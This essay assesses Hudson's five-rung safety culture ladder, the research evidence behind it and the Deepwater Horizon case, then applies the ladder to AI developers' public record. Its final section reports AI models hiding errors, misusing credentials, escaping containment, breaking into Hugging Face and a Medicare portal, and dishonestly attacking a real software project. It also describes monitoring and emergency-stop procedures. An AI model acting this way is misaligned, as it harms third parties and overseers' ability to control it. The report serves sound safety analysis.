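# Patrick Hudson's safety culture ladder as a yardstick for AI developers

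## The five rungs and the theory behind them

The safety culture ladder is a five-level scale for describing how organisations that do dangerous work treat the danger. Patrick Hudson, a psychologist at Leiden University, developed it in the 1990s with the oil and gas industry, starting from an earlier scheme by the sociologist Ron Westrum. Its rungs, from lowest to highest, are pathological, reactive, calculative, proactive and generative. Companies mostly use the ladder to assess themselves, in workshops where staff pick the descriptions that fit their workplace. Whether it would also suit AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, depends on what the rungs mean and how much of the theory behind them rests on evidence.

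Hudson came to the subject by studying accidents. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, a profile of him, puts the start of his safety career after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, in which 167 people died on a North Sea oil platform. Hudson (2014), in *The Human Factor*, dates his team's Shell-funded research on the causes of accidents to the start of 1987. Piper Alpha also shaped the ladder through regulation. After Lord Cullen's public inquiry, British law required offshore operators to manage safety systematically and to prove it in a document called a safety case. Other countries followed, and the big oil companies built safety management systems. Hudson, in *Safety Management and Safety Culture*, warned that staff could run such a system mechanically, and looked to culture for what was missing.

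Flight Safety Australia's *Making excellence possible* credits the term "safety culture" to the International Nuclear Safety Group, which used it to mean the characteristics and attitudes that make safety an overriding priority. Hudson's *Safety Culture*, a paper he gave at a workshop in Siena in December 1999, divides any organisation's culture into four parts: its values, its beliefs about what works, its usual ways of solving problems and its everyday working practices. In a safety culture, all four give safety a special place. Hudson puts most weight on beliefs because he thinks people under pressure follow their beliefs over what they know. Values are the least useful part for telling organisations apart because, in his view, nearly all of those above the bottom rung hold much the same ones. A company's statement of its values is therefore weak evidence of which rung it is on.

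### Westrum's three types

Westrum classified organisations by how they handle information, especially bad news. He traced the differences to what leaders care about: their own power, the rules and territory of their departments, or the mission. The table follows the version of Westrum's scheme that Hudson printed in 1999. "Bridging" means contact between departments.

| | Pathological | Bureaucratic | Generative |
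|---|---|---|---|
| Information | People hide it | People may ignore it | People go looking for it |
| Messengers | Managers "shoot" them | Managers tolerate them | Managers train them |
| Responsibility | People shirk it | Each department keeps to its own part | People share it |
| Bridging | Managers discourage it | Managers allow it but discourage it | Managers reward it |
| Failure | People cover it up | Managers respond with justice and mercy | People inquire into it |
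| New ideas | Managers crush them | Managers find them a problem | People welcome them |

According to Hudson, this scheme came up at a World Bank workshop in 1988. The psychologist James Reason had a variant with about eight stages, including "worried reactive". Hudson settled on five and presented them at a workshop in Tokyo in 1992. He put the reactive rung below Westrum's middle type and the proactive rung above it. He later worked out detailed descriptions of all five with Westrum's co-operation.

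He also renamed the middle type from "bureaucratic" to "calculative". The 1999 paper uses the new word to stress that managers calculate safety, with numerical risk assessments and cost-benefit analyses. In *Risk and profitability*, a talk for Safe Work Australia, Hudson gives a more practical reason: people will admit to being calculating, but they hate to sound bureaucratic. The label has to be one they will accept, because they use the scale to describe themselves.

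### From pathological to generative

Managers of a pathological organisation, the bottom rung, care more about not being caught than about safety, and when something goes wrong they blame the victim. Such a company can still have a clean record. In the Safe Work Australia talk, Hudson compares it to a terrible driver who has no accidents because everybody else on the road keeps out of the way.

Reactive organisations take safety seriously after an accident. Their managers fix what went wrong and wait for the next accident. They tend to blame careless individuals, because the involvement of people is the only obvious thing the accidents have in common.

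Calculative organisations systematically assess risks, collect data and carry out audits. Their accident record may become impressive, but safety remains an add-on that management imposes. When managers tell Hudson that everything is "in place", he asks whether they use any of it, and then whether it is any good. An organisation moves from reactive to calculative by using the standards it had shelved, and from calculative to proactive by making them effective, which is harder. Some managers have told him that they keep procedures that do not work because dropping them would look like a lack of commitment to safety.

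In a proactive organisation, people look for problems before they cause harm. The workforce joins in, although senior management still drives the effort. In a generative organisation, the people who do the work also drive it, and management's job is to get them what they need. Hudson equates this rung with the "high reliability organisations" that researchers at Berkeley had studied, such as the flight operations of aircraft carriers. People in these organisations feel a chronic unease. They stay wary even when there have been no accidents, and take a quiet spell to mean that the next event will be one they have not met before. *What is safety culture?*, a guide from the Energy Institute, which now publishes the ladder, adds the belief that minor problems can quickly grow into failures that threaten the whole system. Hudson pairs the unease with confidence that people can cope with whatever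 does happen.

Hudson's 1999 paper describes the rungs in a table with five rows, each covering one aspect of organisational life. The row on communication reads roughly as follows. In a pathological organisation nobody is informed, nobody gives feedback and the company collects only the data that the law requires. Reactive managers demand figures on failures, deny the problem until they have no choice, and accumulate statistics that nobody understands. Calculative managers have graphs but do little follow-up, and action lags behind knowledge. Proactive managers go out and ask questions, feedback runs in both directions, and the feedback loop is closing at supervisor level. In a generative organisation managers and workforce talk as partners, every feedback loop closes, and nobody needs special safety meetings because safety comes up in every other meeting.

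In the row on working behaviour, the rungs differ in whether managers know and whether they care. Pathological managers do neither, reactive managers know but do not always care, calculative managers care but do not always know, and managers on the upper two rungs do both. Some of the other entries could mislead an outsider. Workers have a lot of freedom at both ends of the ladder, at the bottom because management does not care what they do and at the top because it trusts them. Heaps of safety statistics appear on the reactive and calculative rungs.

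In the table's caption, Hudson writes that the table has served as a "reliable discrimination test", presumably meaning that people can use it to tell one kind of organisation from another. He doesn't report the number of companies or raters, the rate of agreement, or any comparison with accident records. Later studies tested the ladder's reliability and validity. Hudson and Hudson (2021) explain in *Safety Culture Stories* that experienced managers supplied the table's descriptions, which therefore record what people in the industry recognised.

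The top rung, generative, is also the hardest to describe in advance. Hudson argues that calculative organisations all look much alike, whereas each generative one is structured to suit its own work.

### The claims behind the ladder

Hudson sorts organisations into types and also offers a theory of how they change. His 1999 paper makes at least six testable claims. He supports them with reasoning and his experience of oil and gas, but reports no measurements for any of them.

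The first two are that the rungs come in a fixed order and that an organisation cannot skip one. Hudson calls the progression natural and evolutionary. He argues that a proactive culture includes the systems of a calculative one, so a reactive organisation has to build those first. He is less sure about a jump from pathological to calculative, which he calls "probably impossible". Settling the matter would require measuring the same organisations repeatedly over many years.

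The Energy Institute still teaches the rule against skipping rungs. King (2026), in *How the video 'A better conversation' got made*, tells managers that a company with one foot on the bottom rung and one on the top is still at the bottom. Hudson's own account became looser. In the Safe Work Australia talk, he describes a company's position as a footprint, typically with the weight on calculative, the heel in reactive and a few toes in proactive, and says that companies can go down as well as up. This is surely a more accurate picture of large companies, but it makes the rule harder to refute, because an organisation that straddles three rungs never clearly skips one.

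Hudson's third claim is that accidents fall as the culture matures. The 1999 paper illustrates it with a schematic curve with no data points. Hudson's paper on safety management charts a large drop in injuries that led to lost working time, at Shell and across the industry, from 1985 to 1999. However, the chart covers the period in which companies introduced management systems and does not measure their safety culture. Hudson writes that one can infer the effect of those systems from it but not prove it. He adds that in one company a considerable part of the drop came from moving injured workers to restricted duties, so that their injuries no longer counted as lost time.

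The fourth claim is that success can send an organisation back down the ladder. Once the figures improve, managers decide the problem is solved and drop the processes that solved it, which is reactive behaviour. People inside may not notice, because the organisation's values stay the same while its beliefs and practices slip. An organisation can also slip back if managers respond to failure by returning to old methods on the grounds that they worked before, or if the one senior person pushing for change leaves. Hudson calls the slide after success common among companies on the border between calculative and proactive, but he does not count cases.

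As part of the fifth claim, Hudson writes that small organisations probably reach the upper rungs more easily, while large ones will be heavily bureaucratic unless somebody works to prevent it. In the later talk he explains that a small firm has fewer people to persuade and that they know each other. But he also says that small firms often fear a management system will cost more than it returns, and that their clients may not give them the time to improve.

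The sixth claim is that regulators help organisations at the bottom of the ladder but can hinder those at the top. A threat from a regulator can push a pathological company to take safety seriously and move towards a working management system. Further up, an organisation may want to cut some of the specialist safety staff and paperwork that the law requires it to keep, and a regulator who applies the law literally may discourage a promising experiment. Hudson's remedy is goal-setting regulation, in which the state sets the goals and lets the company choose how to meet them. He also approves of regulators who audit advanced cultures less often.

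This last claim deserves more suspicion than the rest because it suits the regulated companies. A firm that overrates its own culture can cite the claim to argue for lighter supervision. Fewer audits for advanced cultures make sense only if somebody can reliably tell which cultures are advanced.

### Hearts and Minds

Hudson insists that safety makes money, yet companies do not climb the ladder of their own accord. He argues that managers on each lower rung have a different reason for staying there. Pathological managers do not care. Reactive managers think that nobody does better and that anyone who claims to is probably lying. Calculative managers know they could improve but are comfortable where they are.

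Hearts and Minds was the programme for moving organisations up the ladder. According to Hudson's *Implementing a safety culture in a major multi-national* (2007), Shell made the original proposal. Hudson's slides date work on the tools to 1998–2005 and record that several other firms, including Exxon, BP and Chevron, agreed to help fund a study of the ladder after an industry workshop in 2000.

The method came from addiction research. The psychologists James Prochaska and Carlo DiClemente had described five stages in which people give up smoking, drinking or overeating. In precontemplation, a person sees no need to change. In contemplation, the person accepts that change is possible but does nothing. In preparation, the person takes the first practical steps and often backslides. In action, the person makes the change, and in maintenance, keeps it up. A person can fall back from any of the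 later stages, but never to precontemplation, because awareness does not go away. Hudson applied the cycle to each move up the ladder, so an organisation goes through all five stages once for each rung it climbs.

Hudson and his colleagues expanded the five stages into fourteen steps for companies to use, grouped under four headings. The first six steps come under awareness. People have to learn that a better state exists, want it, find it believable, think it achievable, hear about others who got there and form their own picture of it. The other eight steps cover planning, action and maintenance. Hudson emphasised awareness because he thought that most change programmes rushed it and handed staff a plan from head office or a consultant. He wanted the people concerned to feel a personal need for change, to believe that they could bring it about and to control how they did it. He cites research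 on motivation to support the importance of these three things. The 1999 paper contains no trial of the fourteen steps in a company.

Shell's programme ended after 2005 and passed to the Energy Institute, a non-profit body for the energy industry. The *Hearts and Minds safety culture toolkit* is still on sale, and the revenue pays for its further development. Its central tool, *Understanding your HSE culture* (health, safety and environment), is a workshop exercise for up to 20 people from across an organisation. The exercise covers aspects of the organisation, called dimensions, such as communication. For each dimension, each participant reads five descriptions, one per rung, and picks the closest. The version in use since 2004 has 18 dimensions. A 2018 edition has 23, with more on process safety, the prevention of major events such as fires and explosions. Participants then discuss the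 results and turn them into specific problems to work on. King describes the tools as an excuse to get managers and front-line staff talking, perhaps for the first time.

Hudson found that the exercise inflated scores because people chose descriptions partly according to where they would like to be, out of self-esteem and loyalty to colleagues. He changed the question to ask where the organisation could reasonably be in 24 months. Participants who had been undecided between two rungs now nearly always chose one. Hudson and Hudson report that under the new scoring people identify the gap between their present culture and the one they aspire to, which allows a correction for overestimating the present one. The Energy Institute's instructions for the workshop still ask participants how they believe the organisation behaves.

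## What interviews, surveys and accidents show about the ladder in industry

Most research on the ladder relies on what people say about their own workplaces. Researchers have interviewed managers, analysed questionnaires and occasionally compared different methods of assessing a company. They have seldom checked the grades against accident records, which is the most important test of a safety scale.

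### Interviews and questionnaires

The detailed descriptions of the rungs come from a 2006 study by Dianne Parker, Matthew Lawrie and Hudson. They drew on earlier literature and interviews in the oil industry, and found that the descriptions made sense to oil industry employees in light of their own experience. This is called face validity, which means that a measure looks right to people who know the subject. A workshop tool needs it because participants have to recognise their own workplace in the descriptions. But people can recognise a stereotype as easily as an accurate description, and the interviews and the confirmation came from the same industry.

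Hudson, Parker and Lawrie (2006) followed up with *Investigating employee perceptions of a framework of safety culture maturity*, which tested statistically whether the descriptions are internally consistent. They split the descriptions into single statements for a questionnaire and looked for groups of statements whose ratings rose and fell together. If the rungs are distinct types, an employee who agrees with one reactive statement should tend to agree with the other reactive statements more than with statements from other rungs.

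Statements from the same rung generally grouped together, but the groupings gave only "partial support" for the distinctions between the five rungs. Participants associated the desirable features of a safety culture with each other, and the undesirable features with each other.

A simple scale from bad to good, with no steps, would produce much the same pattern. So would a halo effect, in which employees who like their company agree with everything flattering about it. Even a clear result would have shown how employees group statements but not whether companies climb the rungs in order. Hudson and colleagues wrote that the framework needed more research to ensure its theoretical basis was sound.

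### Two reviews of the research

Hudson's ladder is one of many maturity models, which place an organisation at one of several ordered levels. Goncalves Filho and Waterson (2018), in *Maturity Models and Safety Culture*, reviewed 41 publications that used such models to assess safety culture. In 28 of them, the levels derived from Westrum's types, usually through Hudson's five levels. Curti, Gallo and colleagues (2025), in *Safety culture maturity models in occupational safety and health*, reviewed 17 newer studies, 12 of which developed a new or adapted model.

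| | Goncalves Filho and Waterson | Curti and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Publication dates | January 2000 to January 2017 | January 2021 to March 2024 |
| Studies that could have included tests | 41 | 12 new models |
| Tested reliability | 11 | 5 |
| Tested validity | 14 tested face validity and content validity; a few went further | 2 |
| Reported no test of either | 18 | 7 |

A measure is reliable if it gives consistent results, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. Both reviews found that researchers mostly build new models and seldom test them. In the older review, 33 of the 41 publications mainly developed or adapted a model, and only four mainly tested one.

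Most of the tests that researchers did run were weak for this purpose. A common check on reliability is Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that is high when people's answers to related questions rise and fall together, but it will also be high if everybody answers out of loyalty. Anyone who wants to grade companies needs to know whether two assessors who visit the same site would choose the same rung. Goncalves Filho and Waterson list only one study that measured this kind of agreement, a 2007 project by Mark Fleming in the Canadian oil and gas industry. It was also the only one of the 41 studies to report how it tested reliability and all four kinds of validity the reviewers looked for. Fleming built his method on site audits because he wanted an alternative to questionnaires.

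The validity tests have a similar weakness. To test face and content validity, researchers typically ask experts or employees whether a measure looks right and covers the subject. Curti and colleagues count two of the new models as validated, one for Indonesian hospitals and one for Indonesian coal power stations. For both, researchers checked whether people's answers grouped as the model's designers expected. That check provides little evidence about whether workplaces with better grades injure fewer people. Goncalves Filho and Waterson recommend that researchers compare grades with safety outcomes in future work.

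The safety scientist Andrew Hale said in 2006 that researchers knew little or nothing about whether a company can climb a ladder like Hudson's at all, and he called for studies that follow companies over time. The claim that companies climb in a fixed order therefore still rests mainly on Hudson's experience.

### Survey scores and accidents

There is more evidence on safety climate surveys, which are closely related to the ladder and ask staff how they currently see the management of safety. *Navigating the Safety Culture Construct* (Cooper, 2016) counted 141 climate studies in earlier reviews, only 12 of which had tried to relate the scores to safety outcomes.

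The studies that did make the comparison are discouraging. In one, with 41,608 respondents in 19 industries, climate scores were related to injury claims, but not after the researchers adjusted for how hazardous each industry was. In another, past injuries predicted climate scores better than climate scores predicted injuries. In a third, the firms with the highest scores later had more accidents than the others. Cooper does cite one study in which climate scores were more strongly related to later incidents, but he attributes this to managers fixing the problems the survey revealed.

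Cooper found better evidence for formal safety management systems, which companies have to build to reach the calculative rung. Accidents at sea, for example, fell after an international code required shipping companies to have such systems, though a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as better ships. Still, the evidence that systems help is stronger than the evidence that attitudes do, which gives some support to Hudson's view that a company needs systems before it can move above the calculative rung. Cooper also rates programmes to change people's behaviour highly, but he helped to pioneer them in Britain and his own consultancy published the review, so that part of his verdict needs independent support.

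None of these studies tested Hudson's ladder itself. But people who use the ladder often collect their data the same way, by asking staff to rate their own workplace, so their scores may not predict accidents any better.

### When methods and ranks disagree

In 2009 the safety researcher Stian Antonsen compared a safety culture survey of a Norwegian oil and gas platform with a qualitative account of the same platform. According to Goncalves Filho and Waterson, he found that the two described dramatically different cultures, and he came to doubt that safety culture assessments can predict anything. One platform cannot show how common such disagreement is, but it does show that a survey result needs to be checked against a second source.

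Part of the disagreement may come from who answers. The National Academies' *Beyond Compliance*, a guide for the American offshore industry, warns that people higher in the hierarchy view the safety culture more favourably, because bad news does not readily travel upward. Senior managers who grade their own company will therefore tend to place it too high, even if they are honest. Managers are still convenient to survey. The dissertation *Validating a Safety Culture Instrument* started from more than 800 questionnaires on safety culture maturity, but most of the respondents were managers at one oil and gas services company who had just attended a two-day training session.

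The obvious remedy is to include people from every level, as the Hearts and Minds workshop does, but workers then have to grade the company in front of their managers. The National Academies call this type of workshop guided self-analysis and generally recommend a diverse group. Where trust is low, they suggest separate groups for each level of the hierarchy, or even for a single department, so that people speak candidly. A mixed workshop is therefore least likely to reveal the problem in a company low on the ladder.

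The guide also explains why a single grade for a whole company can mislead. Exploration and production staff in the same company may approach risk differently, and the culture on a rig may depend more on the contractor that owns it than on the oil company that hired it. The National Academies recommend that companies combine several methods, such as surveys, interviews, observation of work and document reviews.

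Two studies are more relevant to AI developers than the rest because they assessed research organisations. Gordon, Kirwan and Perrin (2007) graded a research and development centre for air traffic management in France. They compared the results of two maturity models, one based on a questionnaire and the other on interviews, neither of which used Hudson's rungs. Moreira and colleagues (2021) used Hudson's rungs in a questionnaire at a university's civil engineering laboratory in Brazil. People can get hurt in an engineering laboratory, but the air traffic centre is the better comparison because a mistake in its research would do harm later, in control rooms and aircraft, and you could learn little about it from the centre's own injury record.

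People can also distort scores deliberately. Goncalves Filho and Waterson warn that comparing companies, or units within a company, for example in league tables, invites manipulation. Hudson's reworded workshop question might correct for loyalty to colleagues, but it would not stop a manager from cheating when a bonus or contract depends on the result. The published descriptions of each rung make it easy to see which answers earn a high grade. The incentive to cheat grows when people outside the workshop will see the grade. Keeping the grade private leaves little reason to cheat, but then outsiders learn nothing from it.

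### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in the Gulf of Mexico while its crew was preparing to leave BP's Macondo well. Eleven people died and 17 were injured. In his interview with Flight Safety Australia, Hudson says the 110 staff on board had been submitting an average of more than 100 safety cards a day, "not that it helped". He uses the case to illustrate how people on the calculative rung can carry out safety routines mechanically.

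A daily count of cards shows that staff are filling them in, but not whether the cards deal with the hazards that could destroy the rig or whether anybody acts on them. This matters because everyday injuries have different causes from a blowout, an uncontrolled escape of oil and gas from a well. Cooper notes that many major disasters, including Piper Alpha and Macondo, happened at facilities with very low injury rates. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) criticises BP's policies for concentrating on production, personal safety and lagging indicators (measures of harm that has already happened).

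Meanwhile, warnings about the well itself were getting less attention than they deserved:

- A few months earlier, a crew working for the same drilling contractor, Transocean, had been slow to respond to signs of oil and gas entering a well in the North Sea. Nobody died, because the gas did not ignite and the safety valves sealed the well. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, Transocean issued an advisory about the incident but did not share it with the Deepwater Horizon crew.
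- On 8 March 2010, the Deepwater Horizon crew took at least 30 minutes to notice a similar problem at Macondo. EHS Today, a trade magazine, reports that BP's John Guide later said he had been concerned at the time that the team had become "too comfortable" because of its good track record. This is the opposite of chronic unease.
- The plan for sealing the well and leaving it changed at least five times in one week, and nobody carried out a formal risk assessment of the changes.

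Accounts of the crew's survey results conflict. Cooper writes that a safety climate assessment had found a strong safety culture, and that people on the rig heard the results a month before the explosion. Urbina (2010), in the New York Times article *Workers on Doomed Rig Voiced Concern About Safety*, describes a confidential survey that Transocean commissioned in the weeks before the disaster. Urbina reports that many workers were concerned about safety practices and feared reprisals if they reported mistakes, and that some thought drilling took priority over planned maintenance. The two may be describing different surveys, or different readings of the same one. Urbina's account is better supported because the newspaper had obtained the survey report, while Cooper gives no source.

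The rig is also hard to place on the ladder, because an assessor could defend any of three rungs by choosing the evidence. The cards look calculative. The fear of reprisals looks pathological, since managers in Westrum's pathological organisations "shoot" the messenger. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that BP had developed a robust system for managing risk after an earlier disaster at its Texas City refinery, but that Macondo did not benefit from it. By Hudson's own test, leaving a standard unused is reactive.

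The case shows that an organisation can produce a large volume of safety paperwork and still have a catastrophic failure. One disaster cannot show that calculative organisations have more accidents than others. Hudson picked this case because the rig exploded, and other rigs may have collected as many cards without a disaster. An assessor should give a company little credit for the number of reports its staff file, and ask what managers did about the important ones.

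### Turning several grades into one

The difficulty of placing Deepwater Horizon on one rung is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that an invented company gets these grades on five dimensions, where 1 is pathological and 5 is generative:

| Dimension | Grade |
|---|---|
| Training | 5 |
| Audits | 5 |
| Safety meetings | 4 |
| Treatment of people who bring bad news | 1 |
| Priority of safety over deadlines | 1 |

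The company's level depends on how its five grades are combined. The average is (5 + 5 + 4 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 3.2, which is closest to 3, so the company looks calculative. The median is 4, which makes it proactive. If the company is rated by its weakest dimension, its grade is 1, which makes it pathological.

Averaging is common nonetheless. At least four of the 17 studies that Curti and colleagues reviewed set the level from an average score. An average treats the steps between rungs as equal in size, although the ladder only puts the rungs in order. It also lets a strength in one area make up for a weakness in another, even though excellent training will not help much if people are afraid to report what they see. The National Academies warn against relying on numerical averages when interpreting survey scores.

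Basing the overall rung on the weakest dimension avoids this, and it fits the Energy Institute's advice that a company with one foot on the bottom rung is still at the bottom. But the rule is very sensitive to mistakes. If each dimension has a 5% chance of wrongly getting the lowest grade, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, with five dimensions, and about 60% with the 18 dimensions of the 2004 Hearts and Minds tool. An assessor who uses the rule therefore needs good evidence for every low grade. Reporting the grade for each dimension without an overall rung is safer, because readers can then see the two 1s.

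### The ladder as a prompt for discussion

Goncalves Filho and Waterson defend maturity models while accepting most of these criticisms. They suggest that so few researchers test the models because the process of using one may matter more than the resulting grade. On this view, the ladder is a tool for developing an organisation. Workshops produce less data than questionnaires but involve staff more. Participants explain why they hold their views and are more likely to feel that the conclusions are their own. The reviewers advise companies to use maturity models alongside other methods.

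This is a good reason to run a workshop. It does not help an investor, a regulator or a member of the public who wants to know how safe a company is, because they did not take part in the discussion and would see only the grade, which this defence does not try to justify. The value of the discussion is also still uncertain. Curti and colleagues found that none of the 17 newer studies had used a maturity model to test whether an attempt to improve safety had worked.

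## What the public record of AI developers shows when read against the rungs

Few people have proposed using the ladder for AI developers, and only briefly. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors inspect the companies that build the most capable models. In a footnote to an appendix, they describe a progression of safety cultures from "pathological" to "generative" and advise auditors to check whether a developer looks for hidden weaknesses before they cause incidents. They do not name Hudson, and call the middle stage "bureaucratic", as Westrum did. They do not explain how an auditor would tell one stage from the next. The paper's 48 listed authors do not necessarily endorse every claim in it, so the footnote is weak evidence that the field wants such a scale.

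Salesforce, which sells business software, has borrowed a different part of Hudson's work. It lists five aspects of a safety culture (leadership, respect, mindfulness, fairness and learning) as principles for the ethical use of AI, but does not place itself on a rung.

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of where an AI developer sits on the ladder. As of January 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of no established precedents for assessing the risk culture of AI companies. The public record consists of incidents, resignations, pauses and policy documents, most of it about OpenAI and Anthropic. Outsiders can compare it with Hudson's descriptions one dimension at a time, but most of the facts fit at least two rungs.

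### How bad news travels

In September 2026, OpenAI published six cases in which its models had misbehaved during training and testing. Among other things, the models hid errors, misused credentials and moved files online (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*). The company was also introducing a new internal process for reporting safety problems (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026). By mid-October it had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June (Fortune, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026).

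The six cases involved unreleased models, so outsiders had little chance of discovering them. OpenAI's decision to publish them suggests one of the upper two rungs. But it published most of them months after the events, and only after a more serious incident over the summer had damaged another company. That order of events is typical of a reactive organisation. OpenAI also chose which cases to publish, and the number of cases is poor evidence of what managers did about them, as the daily count of safety cards was on Deepwater Horizon.

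A breach in Australia is harder to read favourably. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent (a model that uses software tools on its own) broke into a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the government learned of it only in September. If OpenAI's managers knew in June and kept quiet, they behaved like managers of a pathological organisation. If they found out in September, the delay looks calculative, because Hudson's calculative managers care but do not always know. If they found the breach by searching old records for trouble, the search itself was proactive. An assessor therefore needs to know when OpenAI found out, as well as when it told the government.

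In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested one of Anthropic's models with internet access on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off, and the model attacked a real software project. Anthropic has been frank about the incident, calling the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Such candour would fit a generative organisation, but Anthropic could not have kept the incident secret, because the institute had run the test and published its own investigation in the same month. The six OpenAI cases are better evidence of openness, because OpenAI probably could have kept them secret.

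### What happens to the messengers

OpenAI gave two conflicting signals within four days. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that on 28 September 2026 the company delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of concerns its researchers had raised. OpenAI's head of safety systems said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Managers who give up a release date because their staff object are treating messengers as Westrum's generative managers do. But OpenAI may have been responding to pressure it was already under. It had paused training the week before, and its president was due at a White House meeting on AI the day after the delay.

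OpenAI fired three employees on 1 October for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, according to *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026). If they had passed on warnings about safety, firing them was the pathological response of punishing people who report problems. If they had leaked trade secrets or security details, a company on any rung might have fired them. OpenAI's explanation, that they broke the "deep level of trust" needed to keep its systems safe, is consistent with both readings. To choose between them, an assessor would need to know what the employees disclosed, to whom, and whether they had first tried to raise it inside the company.

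Two days later, The Atlantic published an essay by David Robinson, a safety worker who was leaving OpenAI after three and a half years. Robinson called the company's culture "broken". According to KLVI's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026), he argues that safety controls fail repeatedly across the industry and that AI developers should adopt standards like those of aviation and nuclear power. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company ensures its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage. This reply is about the outcome and leaves Robinson's complaint about the culture largely unanswered.

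One resignation essay like this, even by somebody well placed to know, is not enough to place OpenAI on a rung. It could mean that people there feel able to speak only once they are leaving, but unhappy leavers are also more likely to write essays than contented colleagues who stay.

Some current employees criticise their companies in public, which is evidence against a culture of fear. Curi reports that OpenAI's president dropped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and attacked its safety practices, several colleagues who still worked there endorsed the criticism.

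This looks generative, but Curi also gives a less flattering explanation. Very few people can do this research, and competition for them has driven the largest pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Executives may tolerate dissent because the dissenters are so hard to replace. How managers treat a contractor or a junior engineer who brings bad news would be a better test, because that person is easy to replace.

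Three former Anthropic employees and two people familiar with the company told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees, and Hudson would expect a company of that size to have this difficulty. The company responded that it remains true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the center. Five people's impressions are a reason to investigate, but showing that Anthropic has moved to a lower rung would require comparable assessments from before and after the growth.

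### OpenAI's pauses

The clearest evidence on whether a developer looks for problems in advance comes from OpenAI's response to two containment failures. The first is known as the Hugging Face incident, after a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that during internal cybersecurity tests, its models got past the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems and of Hugging Face's, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. The second came on 20 September 2026, when a research model escaped from a restricted training environment and a mechanism meant to stop it failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

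OpenAI described its responses in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* and *Managing frontier AI risk*. Reinforcement learning, which appears in the table, trains a model by rewarding it for good results.

| What OpenAI did | Rung it suggests | Rival reading |
|---|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face incident, stopped research runs in which models could execute code or reach the internet, and reviewed each before restarting it | Reactive: it acted after harm | Proactive: it looked for the same weakness across its research systems |
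| By August, had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold | Reactive: the incident helped to prompt the pause | Proactive: it also acted on early evidence that an unreleased model might be dangerously good at hacking |
| In September, paused training of its most advanced models | Reactive: containment had failed again | Proactive: it accepted delay until it had more safeguards |
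| In late September, proposed requiring structured safety documents before a frontier training run continues | Calculative: it relies on documents and procedures | Proactive: writing them could expose problems before training goes on |
| By November, ran frontier training without live internet access and had its strongest models continually test the containment | Proactive: it looks for weaknesses before they cause harm | Reactive: it is closing the gaps that the last failures exposed |

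On this dimension, the evidence places OpenAI mostly on the reactive rung, with some of its newer practices higher up, because nearly every measure followed a failure. The company acknowledged in August that its monitoring had focused on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered all the runs in which models used tools. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), it also said it was rewriting its main safety policy, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. Hudson's table lists action that lags behind knowledge as a calculative trait.

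The failed stop mechanism supports the same conclusion. A company that regularly rehearsed an emergency stop would probably have found the fault in a drill. By November, OpenAI had a central system that can halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. But under the August procedure, a model could run for an hour after showing suspicious activity before anybody gave that order. OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system picking up the activity, and staff then had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they were expected to pause the work. OpenAI has since made the stop automatic when monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet.

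The strongest evidence in OpenAI's favour is its estimate that new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it monitors, and its statement that the tighter security had delayed its research. Any company can write a policy with little effort, but one that slows its own research in a race with competitors probably means at least some of what it says. However, both claims come from OpenAI, and even a company on the reactive rung spends money after an accident.

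The proposed safety documents resemble the safety cases that offshore oil operators have to write. OpenAI describes full safety cases for AI training as an aspiration, because each new level of capability can bring unexpected behaviour. Hudson's worry about mechanical paperwork also applies to these documents. If a safety case led OpenAI to cancel or change a training run without an incident forcing it to, that would be a good sign.

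A long quiet period would also test OpenAI's chronic unease. If the company is still funding its monitoring and testing its containment after a year without a serious incident, the case for a proactive grade will be much stronger.

### Anthropic's decision not to pause

Anthropic did not follow OpenAI in August. Axios reports that the company said its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. It also pointed to a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. This response could reflect calculative complacency, with managers treating a long document as proof that everything is in place. It could equally reflect proactive work, since a company that prevents accidents has less reason to stop. An assessor who gave credit only for pauses would favour companies with problems that called for one.

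Some of the model's safeguards were off during the July test in Britain, so the test does not refute Anthropic's claim, but it does show how much depends on those safeguards. In October 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's risk report and examined the company's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning models acting on aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that this claim was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

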